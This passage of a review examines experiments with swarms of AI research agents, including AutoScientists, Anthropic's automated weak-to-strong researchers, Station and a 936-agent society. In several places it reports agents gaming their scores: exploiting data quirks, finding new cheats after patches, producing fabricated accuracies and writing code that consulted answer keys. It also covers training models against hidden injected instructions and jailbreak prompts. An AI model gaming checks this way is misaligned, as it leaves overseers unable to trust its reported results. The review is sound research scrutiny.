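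The single agent did better than the reduced swarms in 11 of the 16 comparisons. On Karpathy's script and on binding to blood proteins, it beat all four of them. If these results hold, a group that lacks even one of the swarm's features may do worse than a single agent. Alternatively, the full swarm may have scored unusually well by chance. It had the highest score of the six AI systems in the benchmark on all three biomedical tasks, and top scores tend to fall when someone repeats the experiment, as the hERG score did.

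The hERG task is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that coordination helps. The independent agents scored 0.853, better than any of the three partly coordinated versions. The version without analysts scored only 0.738, but the independent agents had no analysts either, so the lack of analysts can't by itself explain that low score. Perhaps the shared board in that version led every experimenter to build on the same misleading champion. Six separate searches are less likely to all go wrong in the same way. The full swarm also averaged 0.853 over repeated runs, so this task provides no clear evidence that coordination helped.

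Chance could explain much of the difference here too. The test set for binding to blood proteins contains only 34 molecules, so a correlation of about 0.81 has a standard error of roughly 0.06. The full swarm differs from two of the reduced versions by about that much.

The independent agents also had a disadvantage that had little to do with isolation, because they shared one budget. On Karpathy's script, six agents had 50 experiments between them, or about eight each, while a lone agent could run all 50 in sequence, each building on the last. This fits gwern's argument that experiments in sequence are worth at least as much as experiments in parallel. It also means that the test provides little evidence about how six agents would perform if each had a full budget.

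The ablations on Karpathy's script also differed in length. Three of the reduced versions stopped at 50 experiments, while the full swarm ran for 71. Gao, Fang and Zitnik extended the run with predefined teams to 71, and it didn't improve. They argue that the extra experiments didn't help the full swarm either, because it had reached its best score by about experiment 45. But if the full swarm sometimes takes until experiment 54, stopping the others at 50 may have been too early. The version without feedback kept finding improvements throughout its run.

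The researchers ran two more tests of reorganization. In the table's run without reorganization, they had chosen the teams in advance. When the agents formed their own teams but could not change them later, val_bpb improved from 0.9833 to 0.9806. When the run began with the same teams and hypotheses that the full swarm had formed, again without reorganization, val_bpb reached 0.9794.

Gao, Fang and Zitnik take the remaining gap between 0.9794 and 0.9777 as a sign that reorganizing during the run helps, since it is larger than 2σ. However, σ measures how much one finished program varies, and two complete searches can also differ because the agents try different things. The highest of the three full runs ended at 0.9795, so 0.9794 is within the full swarm's range. The other reduced versions fall outside that range, which is somewhat better evidence that feedback, analysts and good initial teams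 matter.

Without analysts, the experimenters also organized themselves more than one might expect. Three of their seven accepted changes to Karpathy's script came from agents exploring a direction that belonged to another team.

### Two agents instead of nine

The researchers also varied the size of the swarm, from one experimenter and one analyst to nine experimenters and five analysts. The protein task in this comparison used the same spike assay as before, but the agents had to start without Kermut.

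| Agents | hERG blocking | Spike protein | Karpathy's script (val_bpb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.780 | 0.874 | 0.9777 |
| 4 | 0.803 | 0.835 | 0.9778 |
| 9 | 0.867 | 0.670 | 0.9777 |
| 14 | 0.843 | 0.506 | 0.9821 |

Two agents did as well as nine on Karpathy's script and far better on the spike protein. The spike protein difference is much larger than the variation between repeated nine-agent runs, which averaged 0.663 with a spread of 0.025. Nine agents did better only on hERG, and that was the run with the lucky score.

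A pair of agents, one analyst and one experimenter, has almost no team structure to reorganize. Yet on Karpathy's script the pair matched the full swarm, while nine agents in predefined teams fell well behind. Reorganization may therefore mainly solve a problem that large groups create. The pair's success also strengthens the suspicion that the analysts' rules and the second-seed test account for much of the swarm's performance. The natural control would be a single agent that follows the rules and runs the test, with its own log and dead-end register.

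More agents can still save time if there are more GPUs. The average time per experiment on Karpathy's script fell by a factor of 1.52 with two GPUs and 2.18 with four. The speedup is less than proportional to the number of GPUs because the agents' reasoning takes as long as before.

### What the matching left out

Gao, Fang and Zitnik matched the swarm and the single agent on experiments but not on tokens. Over the 24 biomedical tasks, the swarm's language model calls would have cost about $3,985 at May 2026 prices, 4.4 times the single agent's $910. The swarm wrote a little over twice as many tokens, and much of the remaining cost difference came from the tokens it read. The authors acknowledge that they did not design the swarm to save tokens.

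Whether this comparison is fair depends on which resource is scarce. If an experiment takes a week on a large cluster, a few hundred dollars of extra reasoning to choose it well is worth the money. Experiments on BioML-Bench were cheap. The whole benchmark allowed each system 144 hours of GPU time, which would cost $576 at an assumed price of $4 an hour. So the comparison matched the systems on GPU time but not on reasoning, which cost more.

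Two later studies controlled for language model use. *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026) compared a different team with a single agent that used the same model and spent the same amount. One task was to speed up a program for an AMD data-center chip. After each had spent $300, the team's version ran 2.13 times as fast as the starting program, and the single agent's ran 1.65 times as fast.

On a second task, which began from an already well-tuned program on Macs, the single agent and the team were close after each had spent $200. The single agent led on the workload it had optimized, and the team led on two others that the researchers had held back. The single agent had spent only $200 when the 20-hour limit ended the test, while the team continued to $509 and improved further. A team can therefore use a larger budget before a deadline, even when each dollar buys about the same progress.

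*Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports a less favorable result. With equal numbers of model calls, a team raised the share of tasks solved by 1.5 percentage points more than a single agent did, a difference well within chance (*p* = 0.80). When the team was allowed two to three times as much computing, both scored 0.739. The team's agents worked in a fixed sequence that began with a planner, so the study did not test a self-organizing swarm. But it shows that extra calls don't automatically improve results, which weakens the objection that the AutoScientists swarm won only because it used more tokens.

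The results also don't seem to depend on one company's model. Gao, Fang and Zitnik report consistent results when OpenAI's Codex replaced Claude Code as the agent.

### No orchestrator on either side

*AutoScientists* presents decentralization as an alternative to systems in which a central planner pursues fixed objectives, but none of its ablations tests the same agents under such a planner. The version with predefined teams comes closest, but its plan could not change during the run, whereas an orchestrator could read the log after every experiment and move agents to a more promising direction.

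A direct test would keep the nine agents, the board, the analysts' rules and the second-seed check, but have one analyst assign all the work. If that version performed as well as the full swarm, the benefit would come from sharing results and revising the plan, and it would matter little whether the agents revised the plan together or one agent did so alone.

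## Nine parallel researchers at Anthropic

The agents in AutoScientists divided the field among themselves before they began. In a study that Anthropic published in April 2026, people instead gave each of nine agents a different starting direction, and the agents then worked without an orchestrator. Another nine agents received no starting directions, so the study also tests what a swarm loses when nobody gives its agents different directions at the start.

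### Learning from a weaker teacher

The agents had to find a way to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI proposed this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) as a stand-in for a future one, in which humans have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak model stands in for the human. The hope is that the strong model has already learned much of what the task requires, so training on faulty labels can bring out that knowledge without also teaching the strong model the weak one's mistakes.

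The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR). It compares the strong model trained on weak labels (the student) with the weak teacher, and with a ceiling, which is the same strong model trained on correct labels:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher gets 60% of the test questions right and the ceiling is 80%, a student that gets 70% right has recovered half of the gap, so its PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student does as well as its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means the faulty labels did not lower its score. A student that does worse than its teacher has a negative PGR.

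When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at GPT-2's level, it typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks, and nearly 80% when they also rewarded confident predictions. The results were much poorer for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, the kind of task Anthropic chose for its agents.

### The agents and their tools

Wen, Qiu and colleagues used two small public models in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*: a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. One training run took less than two hours.

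The nine agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, each in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment. They had tools for training models, a forum for findings and a shared store for code. The sandboxes contained no correct labels. Agents sent their predictions to a remote service, which returned a PGR score. As in autoresearch@home, each agent chose its own next experiment, while the shared records were kept centrally.

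The researchers let the agents choose their own workflow. In earlier trials, they had made agents follow a fixed sequence, from proposing an idea through planning and coding to full training. Those agents did worse because the sequence led them to start full training before they had checked the assumption behind an idea. Agents that chose their own workflow tended to test the assumption first with a small experiment.

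### From 0.23 to 0.97

After 800 agent-hours over five days, the agents' best method had a PGR of 0.97. The work cost about $18,000 in model calls and computing, or $22 per agent-hour. Two human researchers had earlier spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. In the example above, the student would get 64.6% of the questions right with the human researchers' method and 79.4% with the agents'.

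The agents had several advantages, though. They started with the researchers' code for the existing methods and could invent new ones, while the researchers had only tuned existing methods. The agents also worked about seven times as long as the 112 hours two people would put in at eight hours a day for seven days. The result is good evidence that $18,000 of agent work can far outperform a week of tuning by researchers, but it's not good evidence of how an agent compares with a researcher per hour of work.

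The 0.97 score is also probably somewhat too high, because the best of many scores on the same data tends to be partly luck. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this meant the test data was used to choose between methods.

Some agents scored well without solving the problem. They exploited accidental patterns in the data, or obtained the answers without using either model's knowledge. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of the tricks they describe, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, states that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries.

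*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a follow-up in August, had stronger protections against cheating. Agents had to submit a trained model instead of a list of predictions, and another model checked their code before it ran. Chen, Wen and Kirchner still flagged 39 of 1,601 proposed methods (2.4%) as attempts to cheat. Only one of these reached the top three on its leaderboard.

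### Which methods carried over

Wen and colleagues tested two methods that agents had developed on the chat data on two new tasks, judging mathematical answers and judging computer code. The better method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The researchers' own best method reached about half that on code. The other agent-developed method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's predictions before any training, and this model was much weaker at code.

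This is a better test than the original score because the agents had not developed the methods on these tasks. It is not fully independent, though, because the researchers allowed the methods' numerical settings to be tuned again for the new data.

They also tried one method in Anthropic's production training system, on Claude Sonnet 4. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes the method as the agents' most effective, but the full report identifies it as one with a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data. The 0.97 method therefore seems not to have been tried in production.

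The way the 0.78 method works helps explain why it failed. It estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of example, then combines the teacher's label with the strong model's own opinion. Suppose the teacher prefers reply A, and on pairs like this one it is right 60% of the time, whichever reply is better. The untrained strong model gives A only a 30% chance. Bayes' rule combines the two:

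(0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7) ≈ 0.39

The corrected label leans toward reply B. The method trains the student on such labels, uses the student's improved predictions to correct them again, and repeats this once more. But if the strong model starts at 50%, the formula gives 0.6 and the teacher's label stands. In the production trial, the strong model's predictions were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited those predictions poorly, since they only asked the model to choose A or B without any reasoning.

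Methods that agents tune on a narrow test may fail elsewhere, as happened in the August follow-up. Chen and colleagues had a team of agents train a model to ignore instructions hidden in the text it was processing. On the one benchmark the team could see, its best method closed 71% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. On two other benchmarks for the same fault, the method closed 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 12% on the other. Chen and colleagues therefore scored each method in their main runs on three to five benchmarks.

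### Nine directions or none

Each agent in the April study started with a deliberately vague direction. One was told to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another was told to give some training examples more weight than others. After that, the agents could decide for themselves what to do.

To see how varied the work remained, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as data filtering, distillation and self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They then calculated the Shannon entropy of the agents' current ideas:

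*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of agents working in family *i*. If nine agents each work in a different family, each share is 1/9 and the entropy is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. If six work on self-training and three on distillation, the entropy is −(⅔ log₂ ⅔ + ⅓ log₂ ⅓), or 0.92 bits. If all nine work in the same family, it is zero. Raising 2 to the power *H* gives the effective number of families, which is 9 in the first example, 1.9 in the second and 1 in the third.

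Entropy soon collapsed in the team without directions as its agents crowded into self-training and a few other families of methods, while the work of the team with directions stayed varied. The team without directions also progressed more slowly and finished at a little under 0.69, almost three times the researchers' 0.23, compared with 0.97 for the other team.

That is a large difference, but there was only one team of each kind. The error bands around the entropy curves come from resampling the agents within a team, so they can't measure how differently another team of the same kind might have behaved.

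The directions may also have helped by suggesting useful ideas. Even an agent working alone, if told to use interpretability tools, might find a good method that it would never have looked for otherwise. Giving all nine agents the complete list and letting each choose would have separated the value of the suggestions from the value of spreading the agents out.

Spreading out is most useful when nobody can predict which direction will work, as seems to have been the case here. Agents succeeded in many directions the researchers had expected to fail. Five methods described in the report, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93, work in quite different ways. One searches the strong model's internals for a signal that behaves like truth, while another trains on the teacher's most confident labels before adding the rest.

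The main lesson for swarms in which nobody assigns directions is that a shared forum doesn't stop agents from choosing the same ones, since the crowded team had the same forum as the other team. But a swarm doesn't need an orchestrator to copy the successful team, because that team's directions were assigned only once, before the work began. The task file could list nine directions, and each agent's program could draw one at random. Nine independent draws would cover about six of the directions on average, while agents that claimed directions on a board could cover all nine.

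Someone would still have to write the list, and having the model write it may not work. During development, Wen and colleagues had Claude generate a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and the agents that used it did much worse. Too many of the ideas fell into a few directions, such as self-training. Many also sounded sensible but failed in practice, and agents that had committed to them wasted effort when they would otherwise have changed direction after the first bad results.

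*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) provides a separate measurement of the same crowding, using the effective number of distinct ideas in the proposals that different groups of agents submitted on a model-training task. A single agent had 39.3, and ten parallel agents with identical prompts had only 41.1. A group of specialists with different roles had 74.1. However, the count depends on how similarly the proposals are worded, and specialists would use different vocabulary even if their ideas were no better.

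### Seven runs instead of one

The August study repeated the test of starting points more thoroughly and found no benefit. Its teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for ways to train common faults out of small models. Each agent read a shared survey of the literature and its teammates' results, wrote up a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes and posted the outcome. This routine was more fixed than April's and worked well. According to Anthropic, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score on the ten faults studied.

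Chen and colleagues compared three kinds of team working on one fault, a model's tendency to give in to prompts designed to get around its safety training. They ran seven teams with no starting idea, seven that shared one idea from a human researcher, and seven in which each of the five agents had a different human idea. All three kinds did about equally well, with the teams given no starting idea slightly ahead.

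The five different ideas made the early work more varied than a shared idea did, with an entropy of 1.9 bits (about 3.7 effective families) compared with 1.5 bits (about 2.8). But the advantage disappeared within about 20 methods, and in the second half of the runs all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, or 1.3 effective families.

The August experiment, with seven runs of each kind, is stronger evidence than April's single pair of teams, but it doesn't show that variety is useless. The directions given in April kept the agents' work varied, but the ideas given in August did so only briefly. Each August agent started from one specific method and could abandon it after a fair try, and all of them had read the same survey. They also used a newer model on a different problem. If variety helps only while it lasts, both results could be right. Alternatively, the April team with directions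 may have been lucky.

Evidence on whether varied teams do better is also mixed. Chen and colleagues found no link between variety and score across the ten faults, since variety stayed roughly flat or fell slightly while scores rose. But they tracked the best score so far, which can only rise, so this comparison could easily miss a benefit. *FML-bench* (2025) found that when different agent programs used the same language model, those that explored more widely tended to do better. This is a correlation, and good program design might explain both the variety and the success. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) cites a similar result by Audran-Reiss and colleagues, who also changed how varied the agents' ideas were in a controlled experiment and found that performance changed with it, which is better evidence that variety itself matters.

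Agreement among agents can also be justified. On two of the August faults, the agents first trained models to imitate good answers, then switched to training on pairs of better and worse answers after that method began to score higher. On sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, 98% of the proposals used the same published technique. If that technique is the best available, making agents avoid it would gain little.

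Chen and colleagues tried something close to that in two extra runs, where agents could test only methods that a language model judged surprising. On sycophancy, the restricted team beat the ordinary team on the benchmarks, but its method did worse in a separate audit using simulated conversations. On power-seeking behavior, the restricted team matched the ordinary team on the benchmarks and did much better in the audit. So pushing agents away from the obvious choice can help, but two runs are too few to tell when.

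### Three ways to find a colleague's result

While developing the April system, Wen and colleagues compared three ways for agents to read each other's findings. In the first, agents searched a database of findings by keyword. In the second, they used a more flexible search service. In the third, a program copied all the findings into every agent's sandbox as ordinary files that the agent could browse and search.

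The local copies worked best. Keyword search finds only what an agent thinks to ask for, and agents that had the search service still sent it short, keyword-like queries. With local copies, agents came across useful results they wouldn't have known to look for. Khan and colleagues make a similar argument for gossip.

This suits a swarm without a central store, because gossip with occasional reconciliation also leaves every agent with a full copy. But the researchers did not test the three methods at full scale, and they give no scores for them. Nine agents whose training runs can take up to two hours produce far fewer findings than 64 agents running five-minute experiments. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on optimizing code, agents with access to the full record and to other agents' programs did worse, so a full copy on disk may help only if the agent reads it selectively.

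### The team without a forum

The April study had no comparison group of agents working without communication, and it doesn't report how often agents built on each other's findings, so it can't show how much the forum contributed to the 0.97 result. Nine agents working separately in different directions would also have had nine chances to find a good method, and the best of them might have come close to 0.97.

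In the August study, Chen and colleagues did run that control, but only once. They removed the forum and leaderboard from a team working on sycophancy, so its five agents couldn't see each other's results. After 150 scored methods, the best one had closed 17.1% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 23.3% for the ordinary team.

Chen and colleagues call the six-point drop without the forum only suggestive, because repeated runs of the same setup differed by more than that. In another test, they removed internet access but left the agents a survey of the literature, and the result rose to 29.4%. This apparent gain is about as large as the apparent loss from removing the forum, which is another reason not to read much into a six-point gap.

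A proper test would be affordable. If results varied between runs with a standard deviation of six points, about 16 teams with the forum and 16 without would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of six points. Chen and colleagues estimate that model calls cost about $4 per agent-hour, so 32 teams of five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $31,000, plus the cost of GPUs.

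## Research without a score: Station and the Society of AI Scientists

Anthropic's agents could try any method, but a remote service scored every attempt. Nearly all the swarms described so far have relied on such a score. Many research questions don't have one, such as "How does this neural network plan ahead?", which has better and worse answers that no program can rank.

Without a score, agents have to judge which results matter, and researchers in the field may disagree with them. Agents may also drift toward questions that are easy to investigate and then argue that these are the important ones. This is called the streetlight effect, after the joke about a man who looks for his lost keys under a street lamp because that's where the light is.

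### Papers instead of a leaderboard

*AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) describes an early system modeled on scientific publishing, in which groups of agents posted papers to a server and searched for each other's. Each group, called a laboratory, had agents in roles such as PhD student and professor. The work still had a score, because the laboratories were looking for better ways to prompt OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, but the agents learned about earlier results by reading papers.

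In the course of writing 40 papers, one laboratory that could read its own earlier work raised the model's accuracy from 70.2% to 78.2%. Without access to that work, accuracy stalled at about 74%. Three laboratories sharing the server reached 79.8%, at three times the cost. This is weak evidence that they helped each other, because they solved only eight more problems than the single laboratory, and their best result came from 120 papers instead of 40. The three laboratories passed 76% after seven papers, while the single one needed 23. But each of the three had probably written seven by then, which would make 21 in total, about as many as the single laboratory needed.

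Some of the papers contained invented results. When a program crashed, an automatic repair step sometimes deleted the core of the method and left code that printed plausible accuracies. Schmidgall and Moor therefore checked the code and its output by hand before reporting any accuracy. Such checks are practical for percentages but much harder for explanations.

More recent agents still struggle with questions that have no score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model credit. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers like conference submissions and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help, but both gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and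 never fundamentally changed their approach after that. They requested dozens of AI reviews, none of which recommended acceptance, and mostly responded by adding caveats.

### Station

When a lone agent gives up on an idea too early, no other agent is there to pursue it. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tested whether a swarm does better, using an environment they call Station. Three of Station's six agents run on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, two on Claude Opus 4.8 and one on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A run lasts 300 ticks, and in each tick every agent receives one message from the environment and replies once.

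The agents choose their own research directions. To run an experiment, an agent describes it in words, and a coding assistant writes and runs the program. Agents can write to each other privately, discuss work on a forum, and submit papers to a shared archive, where an AI reviewer decides which to accept. The forum and the archive together serve as a shared board. New agents cannot see the others' work for their first 20 ticks. An agent normally stays for at most 150 ticks, but it can leave its name and notes to a successor.

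Du and Chung added two mechanisms to keep agents from dropping hard questions. The first is a Supervisor, a role the GPT-5.5 agent takes on when it publishes a paper. The other agents must send the Supervisor a research proposal and commit to their direction for at least 60 ticks. The Supervisor checks on them regularly and rejects almost all requests to change direction early, even after negative results. It is not allowed to suggest directions, run experiments or publish.

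The other mechanism, Meta Reflection, requires each agent to stop every 50 ticks and review its own work as if it were an outside expert. GPT-5.5 writes these reviews, whichever model the agent normally uses. The prompts vary, but include questions such as whether the agent has dismissed a whole class of methods after one failed run, or whether a human expert would find its recent ideas interesting.

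### The rediscovery test

To measure progress without a score, Du and Chung took three papers that had earned oral presentations at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. They divided each paper's findings into a list of 10 to 12, then gave the agents the paper's main question and experimental materials, without its findings or web access. After a run, another AI agent combined the swarm's work into a report of about 8,000 words, and a GPT-5.5 grader counted how many of the listed findings the report stated and supported with evidence.

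The first paper studies a neural network that plays a box-pushing game. It uses simple classifiers, called probes, trained to read the network's plans from its internal state. It also describes how the network forms and revises these plans, and shows that altering them changes the network's behavior. The second paper shows that a language model's outputs for one context can be approximated by combining its outputs for other contexts. The third explains how recurrent networks, which process their input step by step, remember and forget.

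Du and Chung ran the same tasks on two systems with central control. In OpenAI's Codex Multiagent-v2, a root agent hands out work to other agents. In AI Scientist-v2, a program manages a branching search through possible experiments. They ran Codex Multiagent-v2 three times per task, and AI Scientist-v2 three times per task with each of three language models.

| Task | Findings on the list | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
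|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning in a game | 11 | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Structure in language model outputs | 12 | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| Memory in recurrent networks | 10 | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0–11.1% |
| Average | | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

Station did best on the findings that come early in an investigation. On the planning task, it recovered 99% of the findings about probes and a little over 60% of the rest. It missed that the network plans forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. On the second task, the agents found the structure but recovered only 18.5% of the findings about how to use it.

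The third task shows the streetlight effect. The original authors wanted to explain how the networks forget. Station's agents often tried to improve the networks' memory instead, which gave them a number to optimize. They recovered only 7.4% of the findings about sudden forgetting.

Scoring reports against a list of findings favors breadth, and so favors several agents following different directions, but breadth alone doesn't explain Station's lead. On the planning task, the combined reports from all 12 runs of the other systems would have covered at most about five of the 11 findings, while an average Station run covered more than eight. According to Du and Chung, the other systems often chose unsuitable things to probe for at the start, which weakened all their later work. A swarm whose agents choose separately is less exposed to one bad early choice.

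Du and Chung don't attribute the gains to decentralization, because the systems also differed in their mix of language models and in how they organized the work. A closer test would run the same six agents without the archive, mail or forum, and combine their findings into one report at the end. Du and Chung haven't run that test, so we can't tell from the 62.7% how much the agents gained from reading each other's work.

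The grading seems reasonably reliable. One of the planning paper's authors marked six reports without knowing which system had written them, and agreed with the grader on 64 of 66 judgments, all on the planning task. However, Stephen Chung co-wrote the planning paper, and he and Du wrote the lists and prepared the materials. Station also had its highest score and largest lead on this task. This calls for caution more than doubt, because Chung and Du fixed the lists before running Station and gave every system the same materials, and Station led by more than 30 points on the other two tasks.

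### What the Supervisor changes

When Du and Chung removed both the Supervisor and Meta Reflection, recovery on the planning task fell from 75.8% to 57.9% (from about 8.3 findings to 6.4). The agents still probed the network but built less on what they had found, and the largest losses were in experiments that altered the network's plans.

So a decentralized system seems to have gained from a supervisor. But this Supervisor does much less than an orchestrator. Agents choose their own work, and the Supervisor decides only whether they may stop working on it. A software rule that blocked changes of direction for 60 ticks might have much the same effect. The role also leaves the swarm with one fewer researcher, since the only GPT-5.5 agent has to give up its own experiments.

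A rule like this makes more sense when agents have no score. In Karpathy's loop, an agent can abandon an idea after five minutes because val_bpb shows, more or less reliably, that the idea didn't help. An agent trying to explain how a network plans has no such measure, so it can't easily tell a bad idea from an unfinished one. If it changes direction whenever results are disappointing, it will keep starting over at the early, easy stages of new projects.

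The same rule can also keep an agent working on a poor idea. Du and Chung asked an author of the planning paper to rate 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond the paper's findings. The author scored 75% of them 1 or 2 out of 5 and commented that they focused on minor details. Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed partly because they stuck with unpromising approaches, and requiring them to commit for longer would have made that worse.

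Du and Chung removed the two mechanisms together, so the ablation can't separate their effects. It also covered only one task, with three runs. Their other evidence is indirect. Agents stayed with a project for 67 ticks on average with the mechanisms and 55.5 without, but a minimum commitment of 60 ticks would lengthen projects whether or not it improved the research. After 71.7% of the 92 reflections, agents ran experiments that deepened or checked their existing work, but there is no figure for how often they do this without a reflection.

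The timing also weakens the argument for persistence. After 100 ticks, the full Station had recovered 72.4% of the planning findings, more than the reduced version did in 300. An agent could have finished at most one commitment and two reflections in those 100 ticks. The remaining 200 ticks raised the average over all three tasks only from 61.2% to 62.7%. If the mechanisms helped, they seem to have done so mainly by improving the first project rather than through long persistence.

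Even without them, Station recovered three times as many planning findings as the best version of AI Scientist-v2, so most of its lead must come from something else, such as the mix of models, the separate choices of direction or the shared archive.

### Tokens and training data

Du and Chung gave the other systems at least as much experiment time as Station used on average, but they did not match the number of tokens. On the planning task, Station wrote 7.5 to 9 million tokens per run, about twice as many as Codex Multiagent-v2. The extra tokens don't explain Station's better results, because it had made most of its discoveries by tick 100, when it had written only 3.2 to 3.5 million. On the memory task, AI Scientist-v2 wrote at least four times as many tokens as Station and recovered far less.

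These counts include only what the models wrote. In the AutoScientists comparison, much of the swarm's extra cost came from what its agents read. A Station agent can carry up to about 300,000 tokens of earlier conversation, so Station may have cost more than its output suggests.

A more serious concern is that the language models may have learned the findings during training. The models' training data ends between January 2025 and January 2026. Du and Chung date the earliest paper, on planning, to April 2025, but ICLR posts submissions online the autumn before each conference. The planning paper was therefore probably public before all of the models' cutoffs, and the other two papers before the latest cutoff.

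Du and Chung reply that the models recovered few of the findings when they ran in the other systems or were asked directly, so memory alone isn't enough. That is a good argument against simple recall, but a half-remembered result could still help an agent choose the right experiment, and a long run with many agents gives them more chances to use such memories. Du and Chung also point out that a report has to give experimental evidence for each finding. However, the grader reads only the report, not the code, so it can't tell whether the evidence is sound.

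Kirgis and colleagues avoided this problem by using unpublished papers. However, their reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. Running Station on unpublished papers would show how much its score depends on training data.

### Two questions with no paper behind them

Du and Chung also gave Station two questions with no paper to rediscover. One was about subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data unrelated to that trait. For example, a student model comes to prefer cats after training on digit sequences written by a teacher model that prefers cats. The agents found that this transfer first grows and then shrinks as the student gets more trainable weights. Human researchers reported the same pattern in a paper released after the training cutoff of the agents' models, so the agents probably discovered it independently.

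But later work by Lawrence Feng showed that the pattern disappears when students of each size have a well-chosen learning rate and enough data. The agents and the human researchers had both found a real pattern in their setup, but it was less general than it looked. So when agents reach the same result as a human paper, that is evidence that they can do what human researchers do, but both may have overlooked the same variable.

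The agents went further than that paper in one respect. Transfer had failed in a student with many trainable weights, and they restored it by training only the early layers. When Du and Chung checked this themselves, the student named cats 30% of the time with the change and 4% without it. The result also held for four other animals, but nobody yet knows how it depends on the learning rate.

The other question was why models that describe images sometimes report things that aren't there. The agents found that halving part of the output of the last two layers raised one model's correct answers from 28 to 35 out of 40. On 1,000 new examples, where the model started with higher accuracy, the change raised it only from 88.4% to 89.2%. Three other models gained between 1.2 and 12.7 points, so the idea seems sound, but a swarm that recorded only the agents' own test would have greatly overestimated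 the benefit for the original model.

### A society of 936 agents

Station is small enough to run repeatedly. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a much larger community that ran once. For twelve weeks, 936 agents belonging to 35 human-run laboratories shared a preprint server and a chat workspace. They wrote 936 studies and exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms that they created themselves. Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, a website for research papers, led the project and published it in November 2026 as *A Society of AI Scientists*. Schmidgall had earlier co-written *AgentRxiv*.

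No central agent assigned work across the laboratories, but people chose the research topics and provided the hardware and budgets. They were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. Most experiments involved open language models with at most 14 billion parameters, small enough that others could rerun the experiments. The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files they came from.

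As in the volunteer runs, most of the evidence is uncontrolled, but the records are unusually detailed and include failures. In 22.6% of the studies, the reported results supported the main hypothesis. After negative results began earning the same credit as positive ones, other agents cited both equally often.

In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly withdrew or revised their own claims before publication, 32 times in all, often within hours of posting them. Agents also audited headline findings by recalculating them from the saved files, and they reproduced every one they tested. This is good evidence that the agents copied their numbers correctly, but it doesn't show that the experiments measured what the agents claimed in their papers.

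### Reading the paper or running the code

In the final week, one laboratory's agents founded the *Journal of Agent Research*. It handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each. Its referees read only the text of each paper.

The referees were missing serious problems, which came to light by accident. When the account that paid for the referees ran out of credit, they stopped work, so the agent serving as editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead. Within 15 minutes, it found a serious problem in each. One program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key, one prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and one script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

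Less than two minutes after the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant. This is a clear case of one agent using another's finding, and it required only one message in a shared channel.

In a test, the text-only referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. The corrected versions acknowledged the limitation, but the referees, in the editor's words, "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". Agents therefore have little reason to be honest about weaknesses when a journal relies on such reviews, since a paper that admits them fares no better.

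The referees were much better at suggesting what to check than at deciding whether a paper was sound. A guest editor turned 276 of their criticisms into programs and ran these on the papers' data. The tests overturned the paper's main conclusion for 77 of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major, and for 24 of the 120 minor ones.

This suggests that a swarm could check results with few resources by having one agent read a result and list possible faults, and another test them on the data. But agents built on the same model may overlook the same faults. MoltJournal, another journal run by agents, tries to reduce this risk by choosing reviewers from different model families where possible (Torres, 2026, *No. 036*). Human reviewers can't easily do this checking instead. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, estimate that they would need months to review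 what their own swarms produced within weeks.

### Misread null results

The agents were worst at interpreting their results. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported a null result, they treated the lack of a statistically significant effect as proof that there was no effect.

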